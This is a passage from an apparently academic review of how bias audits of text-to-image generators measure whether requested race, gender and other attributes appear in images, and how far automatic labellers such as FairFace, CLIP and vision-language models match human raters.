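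Khan and Fu conclude that the categories partly encode stereotypes, because the classifiers agree about people who look typical of a category in the datasets and disagree about others in the same broad group. If human viewers behave similarly, a generator can get a higher rendering rate by drawing stereotyped faces. A generator that gave every "Black woman" typically West African features would probably score higher than one that also drew women who looked Ethiopian, even though the second generator's images would represent Black women better.

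### A sari as a sign of "South Asian"

In the experiments of Freeman and colleagues, clothes suggested race only through stereotypes about status. A sari has a direct association with South Asia and probably influences viewers much more. Suppose a researcher generates 100 pictures from the prompt "a South Asian woman waiting for a bus", and the generator dresses all the women in saris. Raters label the full pictures, and another group labels the faces alone. The results might look like this:

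| How the face looks on its own | Pictures | Labelled South Asian from the face | Labelled South Asian from the full picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly South Asian | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ambiguous | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| More like another group | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 85 |

The rendering rate is 85% for the full pictures and 55% for the faces. The 85% rate is the relevant one for a brochure, because readers will see the sari. If a later step crops the pictures to the face, only 55% show what the researcher intended.

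Suppose instead that the researcher wants to know whether a VLM treats South Asian and white women differently, and the white women at the bus stop wear jeans. Even a rendering rate of 100% would not make the comparison fair, since the VLM's answers might differ because of ethnicity or because a sari looks more formal, more traditional or less practical for catching a bus. Clothing isn't a neutral way of marking ethnicity. *StylisticBias* (2026) varied visual features including fashion, facial hair, glasses, make-up and tattoos, and found that fashion had the largest average effect on the judgements of multimodal models. The clothing pictures showed the whole body and the others only the head and shoulders, so the ranking may partly reflect the framing.

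This problem occurs in current benchmarks. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) used a generator to insert people of seven races into 329 real photographs, and tested whether this misled AI systems that guess where a photograph was taken. In one version, the prompts requested clothes from lists for each race, such as a saree or a salwar kameez for Indian women, and jeans and a blouse or a trench coat for white women. The other version did not specify clothing, but they caution that the generator may have added such clothes anyway.

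To isolate the effect of faces, Niccoli and colleagues also blurred them. Inserting people had lowered the accuracy of one location-guessing system, GeoCLIP, by 26.6 percentage points at the scale of continents. The researchers attribute about 8.4 points to faces and 9.0 to other features of the people, such as clothes, visible skin and pose. They attribute nearly all the rest to people covering part of the scene. So about half of the effect of a person's appearance remained when the face was blurred. This shows how much information about origin a picture can contain outside the face, although the test involved a machine guessing locations rather than a person judging ethnicity.

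Requesting the listed clothes lowered GeoCLIP's accuracy by a further 15.5 points for Black people but only 3.6 for Indian people. The simplest explanation is that Indian clothes add little to the information already in the face. Another is that many of the Indian women were already wearing saris when the prompt didn't request them, so the request would have changed little.

People who know a country's traditional clothes well may not accept them as a sign of ethnicity. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), evaluators judged generated pictures of their own countries. One picture showed the shalwar kameez, Pakistan's national dress, as a theatrical costume rather than everyday wear. A Ugandan evaluator found a kitenge, an African print fabric, "overly exaggerated". A foreign rater might have marked both pictures as successes.

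One solution is to dress everyone alike. For *The India Face Set* (2021), Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues photographed 142 people in India in the same grey T-shirt that the American volunteers for an earlier set had worn. They asked people to remove jewellery and make-up, but let them keep items such as turbans and marks of marriage. A total of 878 Indian and 900 white American participants each judged eight faces, half Indian and half white American. Both groups were better at identifying the ethnicity of their own group's faces. Removing clothing cues such as the sari therefore makes this a better test of what people can read from a face, but it also makes the result depend more on who the raters are.

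A researcher could also generate all four combinations of face and clothing, showing each woman once in a sari and once in jeans. Differences between faces in the same clothes would then reflect apparent ethnicity more directly. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a white woman in a sari may suggest a wedding guest or a tourist, but it would be much better than dressing each group differently.

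### Identities that nobody can see

A more basic objection is that no panel, however good, can verify race or gender from appearance. In their study of Sora, Sun and colleagues call judging identity from looks "inherently impossible" and say that their labels cover only perceived gender and race.

The objection is strongest for transgender and non-binary people. A transgender woman may look like any other woman, so if a generator returns a picture of a woman for the prompt "a transgender woman", viewers can't tell whether it followed the prompt or ignored the word "transgender". They could identify the group reliably only if the generator used conspicuous signs such as a beard with a dress or a pink, white and blue flag. A rendering rate would then count the stereotype as a success and a woman without such signs as a failure.

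Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, studied how three generators from 2022 depicted transgender and non-binary identities. Six annotators labelled 984 images for features such as photorealism, nudity, flags, symbols, and whether anyone was visible or non-white. Two of them labelled an additional batch of 100, on which Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.8, ranging from 0.56 for flags to 1.00 for the presence of a person. These figures don't measure agreement on gender identity, because the annotators never judged whether an image showed a transgender or non-binary person.

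This was a sensible choice, because visible features are enough to show a pattern of misrepresentation. For example, annotators saw nudity in 12% of the images for transgender identities, significantly more than for prompts such as "a woman". Ungless and colleagues also considered recording masculine features on transgender women. They note that nothing is wrong with a transgender woman having a beard, but a generator that draws only such women is repeating a stereotype. So every picture may be acceptable on its own, and the error may be visible only across the set. This point doesn't depend on the model, although their percentages describe generators that are now several generations old.

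They also surveyed 35 people who were not cisgender (their gender differed from the one assigned at birth) and interviewed four of them. One proposal was to ignore the identity word when drawing the person and add a flag or pin. This would make the identity easy to verify, and a few respondents liked that it didn't depend on how someone looks. But its average satisfaction score was 2.8 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for training on more pictures of people who are not cisgender.

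The usual reply to the objection is that a benchmark needs only perceived group membership. Discrimination often depends on what others believe about a person. A shop assistant may follow a customer because he looks Black, regardless of how he identifies. Feliciano makes a similar argument about encounters with police and salespeople. The reply is even stronger for generated people, who have no identity that a label could contradict. If nearly all viewers see a Black man in one picture and a white man in another, a researcher can legitimately test whether a VLM treats the two differently.

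Relying on perceived ethnicity works less well when viewers disagree. The label "perceived as Latino" is incomplete without saying who the viewers were, since people in Madrid or Manila may disagree with a panel in Los Angeles. If a benchmark's pictures all passed a check for looking Latino, it can reveal bias against people who look Latino to those raters, but not against the many Latinos they would have labelled white or Black. A VLM may also classify the same faces differently from the raters.

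The reply mostly fails for transgender people, because as a group they have no shared appearance for viewers to perceive. A researcher can still test how a VLM responds to visible gender nonconformity, such as a bearded person in a dress, as long as they describe it that way in the results and not as "transgender". To test responses to transgender identity, the researcher would have to state it in words, for instance in a short profile next to the picture. The picture could then be of anyone, and the rendering rate would no longer matter.

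## How well automatic labels match human ones

Most large audits use software to label the images. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, ran 47,040 prompts through eight generators and made eight pictures per prompt with each generator, about three million in total. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, list nine earlier audits, six of which involved no manual classification.

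Some researchers still label by hand. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), the research team sorted 15,000 pictures into male and female. They found this easy because the six generators drew people with strongly marked sex characteristics and no androgynous figures. They replaced 68 pictures that showed both sexes or nobody.

### From a picture to a percentage

In a typical pipeline, a detector finds the face and crops the picture to it, a classifier assigns the face to a gender and a racial group, and the researcher counts the labels for each prompt or generator. Common classifiers include FairFace, trained on the photo collection of the same name, and DeepFace, a free software package. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, can also label a face by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a Black person".

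A VLM can label an uncropped image. Mucher and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to reply with exactly one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other, and nothing else. Luo and colleagues preferred a VLM because ordinary face classifiers can confuse the main person with people in the background. But a VLM also processes context, such as a nurse's uniform or a hospital ward. *ContextBias*, which used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, acknowledges that the model's associations with occupations may affect its answers. If a VLM associates nurses with women, it may label an ambiguous male nurse as a woman, and the researcher will record a rendering failure that human labelers would not have reported.

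Automatic labelling can leave some pictures out of the results. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, had to change face detectors because two common ones missed many faces in portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When Luo and colleagues' VLM returned "unknown", their program tried again and discarded the picture if the failures continued. The discarded pictures are probably the unclear ones, so discarding them can raise the rendering rate, as dropping pictures that annotators dispute can.

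### Checking a sample against people

The last step is to compare some of the automatic labels with human ones, and researchers vary widely in how much work they put into it. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 pictures as showing men or women. One author checked 50 of them and agreed with 48 of the labels. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%, and the paper itself describes the check as weak.

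The paper's main finding still holds. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men. If the true share were 50%, DeepFace would have had to label more than half of the women as men, and a check of even 50 pictures would have revealed that. The check is much less useful for individual occupations with a nearly even split. The paper treats results within 9.8 percentage points of 50% as only indicative, but that margin allows only for the sampling error in 100 pictures, not for labelling mistakes.

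Luo and colleagues did far more. Ten trained annotators (three Chinese, two Black, two white, one Latino, one Malaysian and one Indian) labelled 1,000 generated pictures, spread evenly over races, sexes and age groups. The researchers then compared several models with these labels:

| Model | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
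| InternVL, off the shelf | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, fine-tuned on FairFace | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

Without further training, InternVL, an open vision-language model, matched the annotators on sex in every picture. Training it on FairFace photographs raised its accuracy on race by 24 points. Some of that gain may come from learning the boundaries between racial categories, which differ across face datasets.

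Luo and colleagues' test cannot show that the fine-tuned model achieved this accuracy while "surpassing human-level consensus in ambiguous cases", as they write, because it uses human labels as the standard. Any departure from those labels counts as an error, even if the model's answer is more sensible, so the model can at best match the consensus.

A weaker version of the claim, that the model is a better guide to the panel's consensus than one annotator, could be true. It would hold if, for example, a typical annotator matched the consensus on 96% of the pictures and the model matched it on 98.6%. But the paper does not report how often the annotators agreed with each other, how well each of them did alone, or how the model did on ambiguous pictures. The paper also says only that the annotators "cross-validated" the attributes, so it is unclear whether they labelled the pictures from scratch.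 If they were confirming labels taken from the prompts, their agreement with the model would be easier to achieve.

Luo and colleagues' score of 98.6% on four equally common races corresponds to a kappa of about 0.98, much higher than people usually reach with each other. For *EquiSteer* (2026), two annotators labelled 600 generated images without seeing the classifiers' answers. Their kappa was at least 0.98 for gender but only 0.71 to 0.73 for race with five categories, and they disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the best classifier. Luo and colleagues' images were therefore probably unusually clear, or their categories unusually easy to tell apart.

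Software labels should be judged against how well people agree with each other, and Mucher and colleagues also made this comparison. Two members of their team labelled 300 pictures drawn at random from the 45,000 in the audit. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between a person and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 300 pictures, each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.06 in either direction, so the real gap could be negligible or twice as large. The pictures were also easy to label, because the prompts asked for one person facing the camera in the style of an ID photo. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025 and newer VLMs may do better, but no model can match both people's labels on pictures where the two disagree.

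*ContextBias* compared its pipeline with three human annotators, who did not see the prompts, on 1,200 pictures of ten occupations. Kappa between the pipeline and the annotators' consensus was 0.822, not far below the 0.89 among the annotators themselves. The 23 questions covered gender and skin tone, but not race, along with attributes such as clothing, camera framing and the mood of the scene. The study gives no separate human comparison for gender or skin tone, so the overall kappa does not show how accurate the pipeline is on either.

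Correcting for chance also made almost no difference. Raw agreement with the pipeline was 0.826 and kappa was 0.822, which implies a chance agreement of only about 2%. That makes sense if the researchers pooled the labels from all the questions, because labels for different questions, such as "female" and "wide shot", can never match by chance. For a question with two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50%, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.65. The pooled kappa is therefore better evidence that the pipeline matches human labels overall than that it matches them on gender or ethnicity. *IMPLICIT-Bench* reports its human comparison by category, with a correlation of 0.84 between human and VLM ratings for easily visible attributes such as race and gender, and lower correlations for other categories.

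### Errors that lean one way

Kappa does not show whether the software's mistakes cancel out. Suppose one rater labels 100 portraits and counts 50 white and 50 Latino people. A second rater disagrees on 20 portraits, ten in each direction, and so also counts 50 Latino people. A program also disagrees with the first rater on 20 portraits, but always by labeling a white person Latino, so it counts 70. The second rater and the program both have a kappa of 0.60 with the first rater, but the program's count of Latino people is 20 too high.

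Mucher and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.463 for the Hispanic category. When labellers disagreed about whether someone was Hispanic, the other label was white in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. Gemini used the Hispanic label more often than either person did, mainly for people they saw as white. The two people also disagreed considerably with each other about this category, so the low agreement isn't due only to Gemini.

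Some of the results are easier to interpret once we know that Gemini labels people as Hispanic more often than humans do. The audit compared generated pictures with US census figures and found too few Hispanic people in the output of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Human labels would probably have shown a larger shortfall, if Gemini overcounted Hispanic people for every generator. The audit also found too many Hispanic people in the pictures that Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew for prompts naming places, and Gemini's overcounting could explain some or all of that surplus. With a large enough human-labelled sample, researchers can estimate such errors and correct for them.

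Automatic gender labels can also be biased. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three face classifiers on pictures from two versions of Stable Diffusion. All three classified men consistently well, but their accuracy for women varied more between racial groups. When the only labels are male and female, every misclassified woman is counted as a man, so an audit could undercount women in ethnic groups where the software recognises them less well.

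Onoda and colleagues had no human labels, but they show how much a result can depend on the choice of software. They labelled pictures from the same generator with CLIP, FairFace and a small vision-language model (VLM), then calculated a fairness score that is 1 when five racial groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. The score was 0.42 with CLIP, 0.49 with FairFace and 0.29 with the VLM. Their new training method raised the score substantially with all three labellers, so the labellers were more useful for comparing two generators than for describing one.

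### Taking the prompt as the correct answer

Human labels are slow to collect, so some researchers test a classifier on images generated from explicit prompts and treat the requested attributes as the correct labels. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, did this to justify using FairFace. They prompted two generators for groups in which everyone had the same gender and race, such as "a group of three Black women", and kept the images in which a detector found the right number of faces. This left 1,832 faces, whose labels they call "known-correct". FairFace matched the requested race for 95.7% of them and CLIP for 95.3%, and both matched the requested gender for more than 99%. DeepFace matched the requested race for 87.7% and the requested gender for 92.7%.

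These labels are known only in the sense that the researchers know what they requested. The match between classifier and prompt depends on both the generator and the classifier:

$$m = r\,a + (1-r)\,e$$

Here $m$ is the share of faces that the classifier assigns to the requested group, and $r$ is the rendering rate as people would judge it. The classifier correctly labels a share $a$ of the pictures that show the requested group, and it wrongly assigns a share $e$ of the other pictures to that group. The researchers reported $m$ as the classifier's accuracy, which is correct only if every picture showed what the prompt requested.

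The table gives three possible outcomes for 100 pictures from the prompt "an Indian woman".

| What went wrong | People see an Indian woman | The classifier returns "Indian woman" | Match with the prompt | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator drew someone else ten times | 90 | 90 | 90% | 100% |
| The classifier mislabelled ten good pictures | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| The generator drew someone else ten times, and the classifier missed it | 90 | 100 | 100% | 90% |

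The classifier's labels match the prompt equally often in the first two outcomes, although it makes no errors in one and mislabels ten pictures in the other. In the third, all its labels match the prompt even though both the generator and the classifier failed.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also compared the three classifiers with each other and found very high agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for both race and gender. They present this as an independent check, but it doesn't separate the generator's errors from the classifiers' errors. Three classifiers that behaved identically would agree on all 100 pictures in every row of the table. If all three reject a picture, the generator may have failed or the classifiers may have made the same mistake.

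CLIP is not fully independent of the generators, because both generators use CLIP text encoders to interpret the prompt. If a generator draws what CLIP associates with "Indian", a CLIP classifier may label the image "Indian" more readily than a person would.

The high figures are still decent evidence that both the generator and the classifier work for these four races and for simple prompts in which everyone belongs to the same group. If either were poor, $m$ couldn't reach 95% unless the classifier often labeled failed pictures as the requested group. A low figure is much harder to interpret because either the generator or the classifier could be at fault.

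Besides the human comparison, *ContextBias* tested its pipeline on 220 prompts that named an attribute, with ten pictures per prompt from each of four generators. For skin tone, the pipeline's label matched the prompt for all the pictures from Qwen-Image, 73.3% of those from Stable Diffusion XL, 72.5% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 50% from FLUX.1. The prompts and the labelling model were the same each time, so the differences must come from the pictures. FLUX.1 may have failed to show the requested skin tone, or shown it in lighting that led to a wrong label. The study calls the 50% "extraction accuracy", which treats both possibilities as labelling errors.

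The same test gave 99% to 100% for gender, but the prompts were easy. They asked for the attributes that the generators already drew most often for each occupation, such as "a female flight attendant". A generator could produce a woman even if the word "female" had no effect, and a labeller could guess the gender from the uniform alone. Prompts for male flight attendants would have tested both the generators and the labeller better.

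Using the prompt as the truth works better for testing whether a particular feature confuses the classifier. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that generators produced more men when a prompt mentioned a negative emotion, but FairFace, the classifier, might have been mislabelling angry women as men. The researchers therefore generated 4,000 faces per expression from prompts that also named gender, race and age. FairFace's gender labels still matched the prompts, so such mislabelling probably doesn't explain the finding. However, a prompt for "an angry woman" may produce a more obviously feminine face than one for "an angry person", so FairFace could still make more mistakes on the gender-neutral prompts behind the finding.

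The most direct way to check the automatic labels would be to have people label a few hundred of the test faces without seeing the prompts. For another part of their study, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön collected 65 completed sessions in which people compared pairs of pictures and chose the one with more diverse people. These answers support the claim that the method increases visible diversity, but they do not show whether the automatic label on any one face is correct.

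### Categories that make the task easier

The best results on race come from studies that left out the hardest groups.

| Study | Groups allowed | Compared with | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | White, Black, East Asian, South Asian | Ten annotators | 98.6% accuracy |
| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | White, Black, Asian, Indian | The prompt | 95.7% match for FairFace |
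| Mucher and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino, Other | Two team members | κ 0.715 on average |
| Onoda and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latino | Other automatic labellers | κ 0.37–0.45 |

Luo and colleagues excluded Latino people because they consider it impossible to identify them reliably by sight without resorting to stereotypes. This is reasonable, but it means the 98.6% accuracy applies only to pictures of the four remaining groups. A generator given a neutral prompt may well draw someone whom most viewers would call Latino, and the pipeline then has to assign that person to another group or discard the picture.

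Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. When a classifier gave a test face one of these labels, they recorded an abstention. This happened for 2.5% of the faces with FairFace and 7.5% with DeepFace. Every test face came from a prompt for one of the four groups they kept, so an abstention means that the classifier assigned a group the prompt hadn't requested. If the reported accuracies exclude abstentions, counting them as errors would lower FairFace's accuracy from 95.7% to about 93% and DeepFace's from 87.7% to about 81%.

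Merging groups can also raise measured accuracy. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a classifier with a single class for white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. For example, if a test set has 40 white, 40 Black and 20 Latino faces, and a classifier mistakes half of the Latino faces for white ones but gets everything else right, its accuracy is 90%. Merging the white and Latino classes or removing the Latino faces raises accuracy to 100%, although the software hasn't changed. With merged classes, an audit also cannot detect that a generator never draws Latino people.

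Onoda and colleagues kept the Latino category and found much lower agreement. All three labellers agreed on 53–80% of the pictures that FairFace labelled white, Black or Asian, but on only 14–26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. CLIP caused much of the disagreement. In a separate test on real photographs, it labelled 212 of 500 white faces as Latino.

The low agreement on Indian faces is surprising, because Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's classifiers agreed very well even though their categories included Indian. The prompts probably explain part of the difference. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used prompts that named a race, whereas Onoda and colleagues used neutral prompts about occupations. A generator prompted for an Indian person may produce a typical face that every classifier recognises, while the people it produces for "an underwriter" can be much harder to classify. Validating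 a classifier on prompts that name a race may therefore overstate how well it works in an audit that uses neutral ones.

None of the four studies in the table has a category for people of mixed race. Unless their software labels such a person "Other" or "unknown", it has to assign them to one group, and that label will look as definite as any other in the final percentages.

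## How often models draw one person as requested

Early evidence that generators can ignore demographic words in a prompt came from individual examples. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reported that Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, mostly drew people with dark skin for "a poor person". When the researchers tried "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, and some had only gained features such as blue eyes. A prompt for an African man and his mansion produced a simple or broken-down house. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", OpenAI's DALL·E drew visibly disabled people who seemed to be listening to someone else. When the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde", it drew the woman leading the meeting.

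Only the first of these is a rendering failure, meaning that the person doesn't show the requested attribute. The African man and the disabled woman were visible, but his house and her role were wrong. The results for "a white terrorist" are harder to classify. Many of the men had long beards, which Bianchi and colleagues associate with a stereotype of Middle Eastern men, but a long beard doesn't show that a man isn't white. The study set out to present striking cases and did not count failures, so it can't be used to estimate how common they were, even for the generators of 2022.

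### Scores for explicit requests

*HRS-Bench* (Bakr, Sun and colleagues, 2023) scored nine generators automatically on 13 skills, including fairness and bias. Human judgements agreed with 95% of the automatic evaluations on average, but that average includes skills such as counting objects and writing legible text, so it is weak evidence of agreement on gender or ethnicity. The generators are also old, and the code release lists DALL·E 2 and the first two versions of Stable Diffusion among them.

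Later papers give different descriptions of the fairness test in *HRS-Bench*. According to *IMPLICIT-Bench*, it compares the quality of images from prompts that name a man or a woman. Luo and colleagues write that they adapted their measure, the share of images that match the requested attribute, from it. The difference matters because a sharp, well-composed picture of a man would score well on quality even if the prompt asked for a woman.

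Luo and colleagues measured a rendering rate for eight open generators, using a VLM to judge the images. The models did well on sex, worse on age, and worst on prompts about relationships, which usually involve several people. An earlier version of their benchmark, *BIGbench* (2024), also found that recent models did well on sex, but that racial bias was considerable even in the best of them.

These scores combine stereotypical and counter-stereotypical requests. Suppose one generator draws "a female nurse" correctly every time and "a male nurse" correctly 60% of the time, while another draws each correctly 80% of the time. Both average 80%, but only the first is less accurate when the request goes against the stereotype.

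Requesting one attribute can also change another, which the rendering rate for the requested attribute doesn't show. Luo and colleagues found that 51% of the people SDXL Turbo drew for "tennis player" were women. The share was 56% when they added "white" to the prompt and 22% when they added "South Asian". A researcher could therefore get the requested ethnicity in every picture and still be comparing a mixed group of white players with a mostly male group of South Asian players. Naming the gender as well should help, but only if the generator draws both attributes as requested.

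### How a default can outweigh a word

A simple model shows why the same word can be enough in one prompt and too weak in another. Let $p$ be the share of women that a generator draws for a neutral prompt. Suppose that adding the word "woman" multiplies the odds of drawing a woman by a factor $k$, so that the new share $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $k = 50$, the word has very different effects depending on the default:

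| Women drawn for the neutral prompt | Women drawn when the prompt adds "woman" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |

In the bottom row, the word makes women 34 times as common, and most of the pictures still show men.

Real generators don't apply this formula, and $k$ probably varies with the wording and the scene. But the formula suggests that to find out whether defaults cause rendering failures, researchers need to test the neutral prompt and both explicit prompts for the same scene.

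### One scene, three prompts

*IMPLICIT-Bench* uses this design, starting from two collections of sentence pairs that people wrote to test language models for stereotypes. In one pair, one sentence describes Jerome as very fast and athletic, and the other describes Tom the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini turned the two names into the attributes "Black person" and "White person". It then wrote a neutral prompt, "A person sprinting on a track field", and two explicit versions, each adding one of the attributes. The request for a white person is the counter-stereotypical one.

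Qwen-Image, an open generator from 2025, made three images for each prompt. Two VLMs, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, rated how strongly each image showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. The researchers used these ratings to keep only scenes where the neutral images leaned towards the stereotype:

$$\Delta = |s_n - s_a| - |s_n - s_s|$$

Here $s_n$, $s_s$ and $s_a$ are the ratings of the neutral, stereotypical and counter-stereotypical images. If these are 4, 5 and 1, then $\Delta = 3 - 1 = 2$, so the neutral image is closer to the stereotypical one. A scene stayed in the benchmark if its average $\Delta$ was positive for at least one of the VLMs, which left 1,831 of the 4,705 candidate scenes.

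To measure success, the researchers used a different question. They gave a VLM each image without the prompt that had produced it and asked which of the two attributes the image showed, with "neither" as an option. This avoids the bias of asking the VLM to confirm a given attribute.

Qwen3-VL classified 52.5% of the neutral images as showing the stereotype and 5.4% as showing its opposite. Stereotypical requests succeeded in 72.0% of images and counter-stereotypical ones in 48.1%. The table groups the scenes by how many of their three neutral images showed the stereotype.

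| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotypical request succeeded | Counter-stereotypical request succeeded | Counter-stereotypical request produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| All scenes | 1,830 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 16.7% |

The 97.3% is unimpressive because the generator was already drawing the stereotype without the extra word. The last column is more informative, as it shows that almost a third of the counter-stereotypical requests still produced the stereotype when all three neutral images had shown it.

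Counter-stereotypical requests succeeded least often in scenes without a default. Most failures in those scenes showed neither attribute, perhaps because many of the attributes were hard to draw or to see. Among images in which Qwen3-VL detected one of the two attributes, the requested one appeared in 93% of those without a default, 81% of those with a weaker default and 63% of those with the strongest, as the odds model predicts.

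### The woman mover

Qwen-Image drew a man when asked for "a mover helping with relocation". The researchers then asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", and every image they sampled still showed a man.

The benchmark has only three images per prompt, so three failures don't prove that Qwen-Image can't draw a woman as a mover. A generator that succeeded half the time would still fail all three times on one prompt in eight. The phrase "woman mover" is also slightly unusual, and "a woman working as a mover" might have worked better. The average over hundreds of scenes is much stronger evidence than any single example.

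The researchers also tried to reduce the default without naming a gender. In one method, a VLM rewrote the prompt. When it was told which stereotype to avoid, it produced "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender." Another method changed the numbers that the text encoder produces for the neutral prompt. They subtracted the numbers for "A man mover helping with relocation" from those for the same sentence about a woman, doubled the difference, and added it to the neutral prompt's numbers.

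Across the benchmark, this second method lowered the average stereotype rating from 3.39 to 1.99, but the share of images that matched the neutral prompt fell from 87.5% to 67.5%. On a subset of 297 scenes, the average rating was 1.83 with this method and 0.90 when the prompt named the counter-stereotypical attribute. Naming the attribute was therefore more effective on average, despite the failures.

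### Can the labels be trusted?

The success rates depend heavily on which VLM labels the images. GPT-5.4 labelled 59.6% of neutral images "neither", compared with 42.0% for Qwen3-VL. By GPT-5.4's labels, stereotypical requests succeeded 54.1% of the time and counter-stereotypical ones 40.5%, a gap of 14 percentage points instead of 24.

The two VLMs gave the same answer for about 77% of the images and opposite attributes for only 0.8%. Most of their disagreements were about whether an attribute was visible. The rates in the table are therefore uncertain by ten points or more, but the direction of the gap is much more reliable.

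Using one VLM to label both the neutral and the explicit images can make labelling mistakes look like failures caused by a scene's default. For example, if Qwen3-VL tends to label people as men whenever a picture contains heavy boxes, it would classify the mover scene as having a strong default and also wrongly mark some pictures of women as failures. To check for this, the researchers used Qwen3-VL to group the scenes and GPT-5.4 to label the explicit images. In the group with the strongest default, stereotypical requests succeeded 79.7% of the time and counter-stereotypical ones 47.1%. The gap shrank from 44 to 33 points, so shared mistakes may explain some of it but not most.

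The benchmark's twelve raters were student volunteers from the researchers' own group, and they judged 100 randomly chosen scenes. They accepted the association as a real stereotype in 75.9% of their answers and rejected it in 7.3%. Without knowing which prompt an image came from, they rated stereotypical images 3.78 out of 5 on average, neutral ones 3.17 and counter-stereotypical ones 1.60, so the raters could see that the extra words in the prompts had changed the images.

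The raters' average correlated at 0.76 with Qwen3-VL's ratings and at 0.78 with Gemma-4's. Both correlations were 0.84 for the most visible attributes, but they were 0.51 and 0.60, respectively, for the rest. Individual raters correlated at 0.65 with each other. Averaging twelve ratings removes much of the noise that affects a comparison between two raters, so the VLMs' higher correlations with the average don't mean that they are better than people.

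Two cases in the appendix show how badly a VLM can misjudge a picture:

- For the neutral prompt "A person driving a golf cart to help someone on a resort path", people gave the image an average of 4.25 for a racial stereotype, and Qwen3-VL gave it 0.
- For "A woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall", a counter-stereotypical request, people gave the image 0.42. Both VLMs gave it 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as masculine even though the picture showed a woman.

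The second mistake is more worrying for the rendering rate because the three-way question would then count a correct picture as a failure, mainly in counter-stereotypical scenes. Such errors may not be very rare. Qwen3-VL ranked the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical images in the opposite order from the human raters in 12 of the 100 scenes, and Gemma-4 did so in 16.

The human study supports the VLM ratings that the researchers used to select scenes. It doesn't directly test the labels behind the success rates, because the human raters never answered the three-way question. Having people answer it for a few hundred of the images from explicit prompts would show how many of the reported failures are real.

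### Attributes that a picture can hardly show

Some requests fail because viewers can't tell from a picture whether the person has the requested attribute. One scene in the benchmark is a man painting in an art studio, and the two explicit prompts specify that he is gay or straight. Any picture of a man painting fits both. Another pair of prompts describes a person with or without autism at a birthday party.

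The researchers looked for such cases with two checks. If a generator can draw both attributes and a VLM can tell them apart, both explicit requests should often succeed, and the VLM should seldom answer "neither" for the neutral images. Each cell in the table lists the figure from Qwen3-VL first and the one from GPT-5.4 second.

| Type of stereotype | Scenes | Both requests succeeded | "Neither" for neutral images |
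|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 37 | 57% / 49% | 39% / 51% |
| Gender | 370 | 53% / 44% | 27% / 44% |
| Race-colour | 66 | 44% / 18% | 50% / 77% |
| Race | 428 | 35% / 27% | 52% / 67% |
| Religion | 67 | 20% / 15% | 55% / 69% |
| Social class | 73 | 12% / 5% | 72% / 83% |
| Sexual orientation | 25 | 8% / 5% | 91% / 95% |
| Nationality | 35 | 7% / 4% | 86% / 93% |
| Disability | 18 | 6% / 4% | 87% / 96% |

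The two rows for race come from different source collections. The researchers treat the last four types as unsuitable for measuring defaults or success rates. If a generator shows no sign of a stereotype about gay men, it may have none, or it may have one that isn't visible in pictures. Removing these types hardly changes the main result, because they cover only 151 scenes. In the group with the strongest default, the success rate for counter-stereotypical requests rises from 53.5% to 54.2%.

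The checks don't show whether a failure comes from the generator or the VLM. The "disability" category would include failed requests for both wheelchair users and autistic people. A wheelchair is easy to draw and to see, so a failed request for a wheelchair user would be a real rendering failure, but a failed request for an autistic person may not indicate any error.

The category names can also mislead. One scene filed under gender shows gentlemen going around together, and its explicit prompts specify whether they are wealthy or homeless. One filed under race contrasts impoverished with wealthy Eritreans. Another 698 scenes involve stereotypes about professions, such as whether a chess player is smart or dumb. So neither the overall success rate of 48.1% nor the 53% in the gender row measures how often models draw the requested gender or ethnicity. The researchers have released the prompts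 and images, so others could calculate a separate rate for the scenes that contrast men with women or Black people with white people, which would be more useful here than any number in the paper.

### How selection affects the rates

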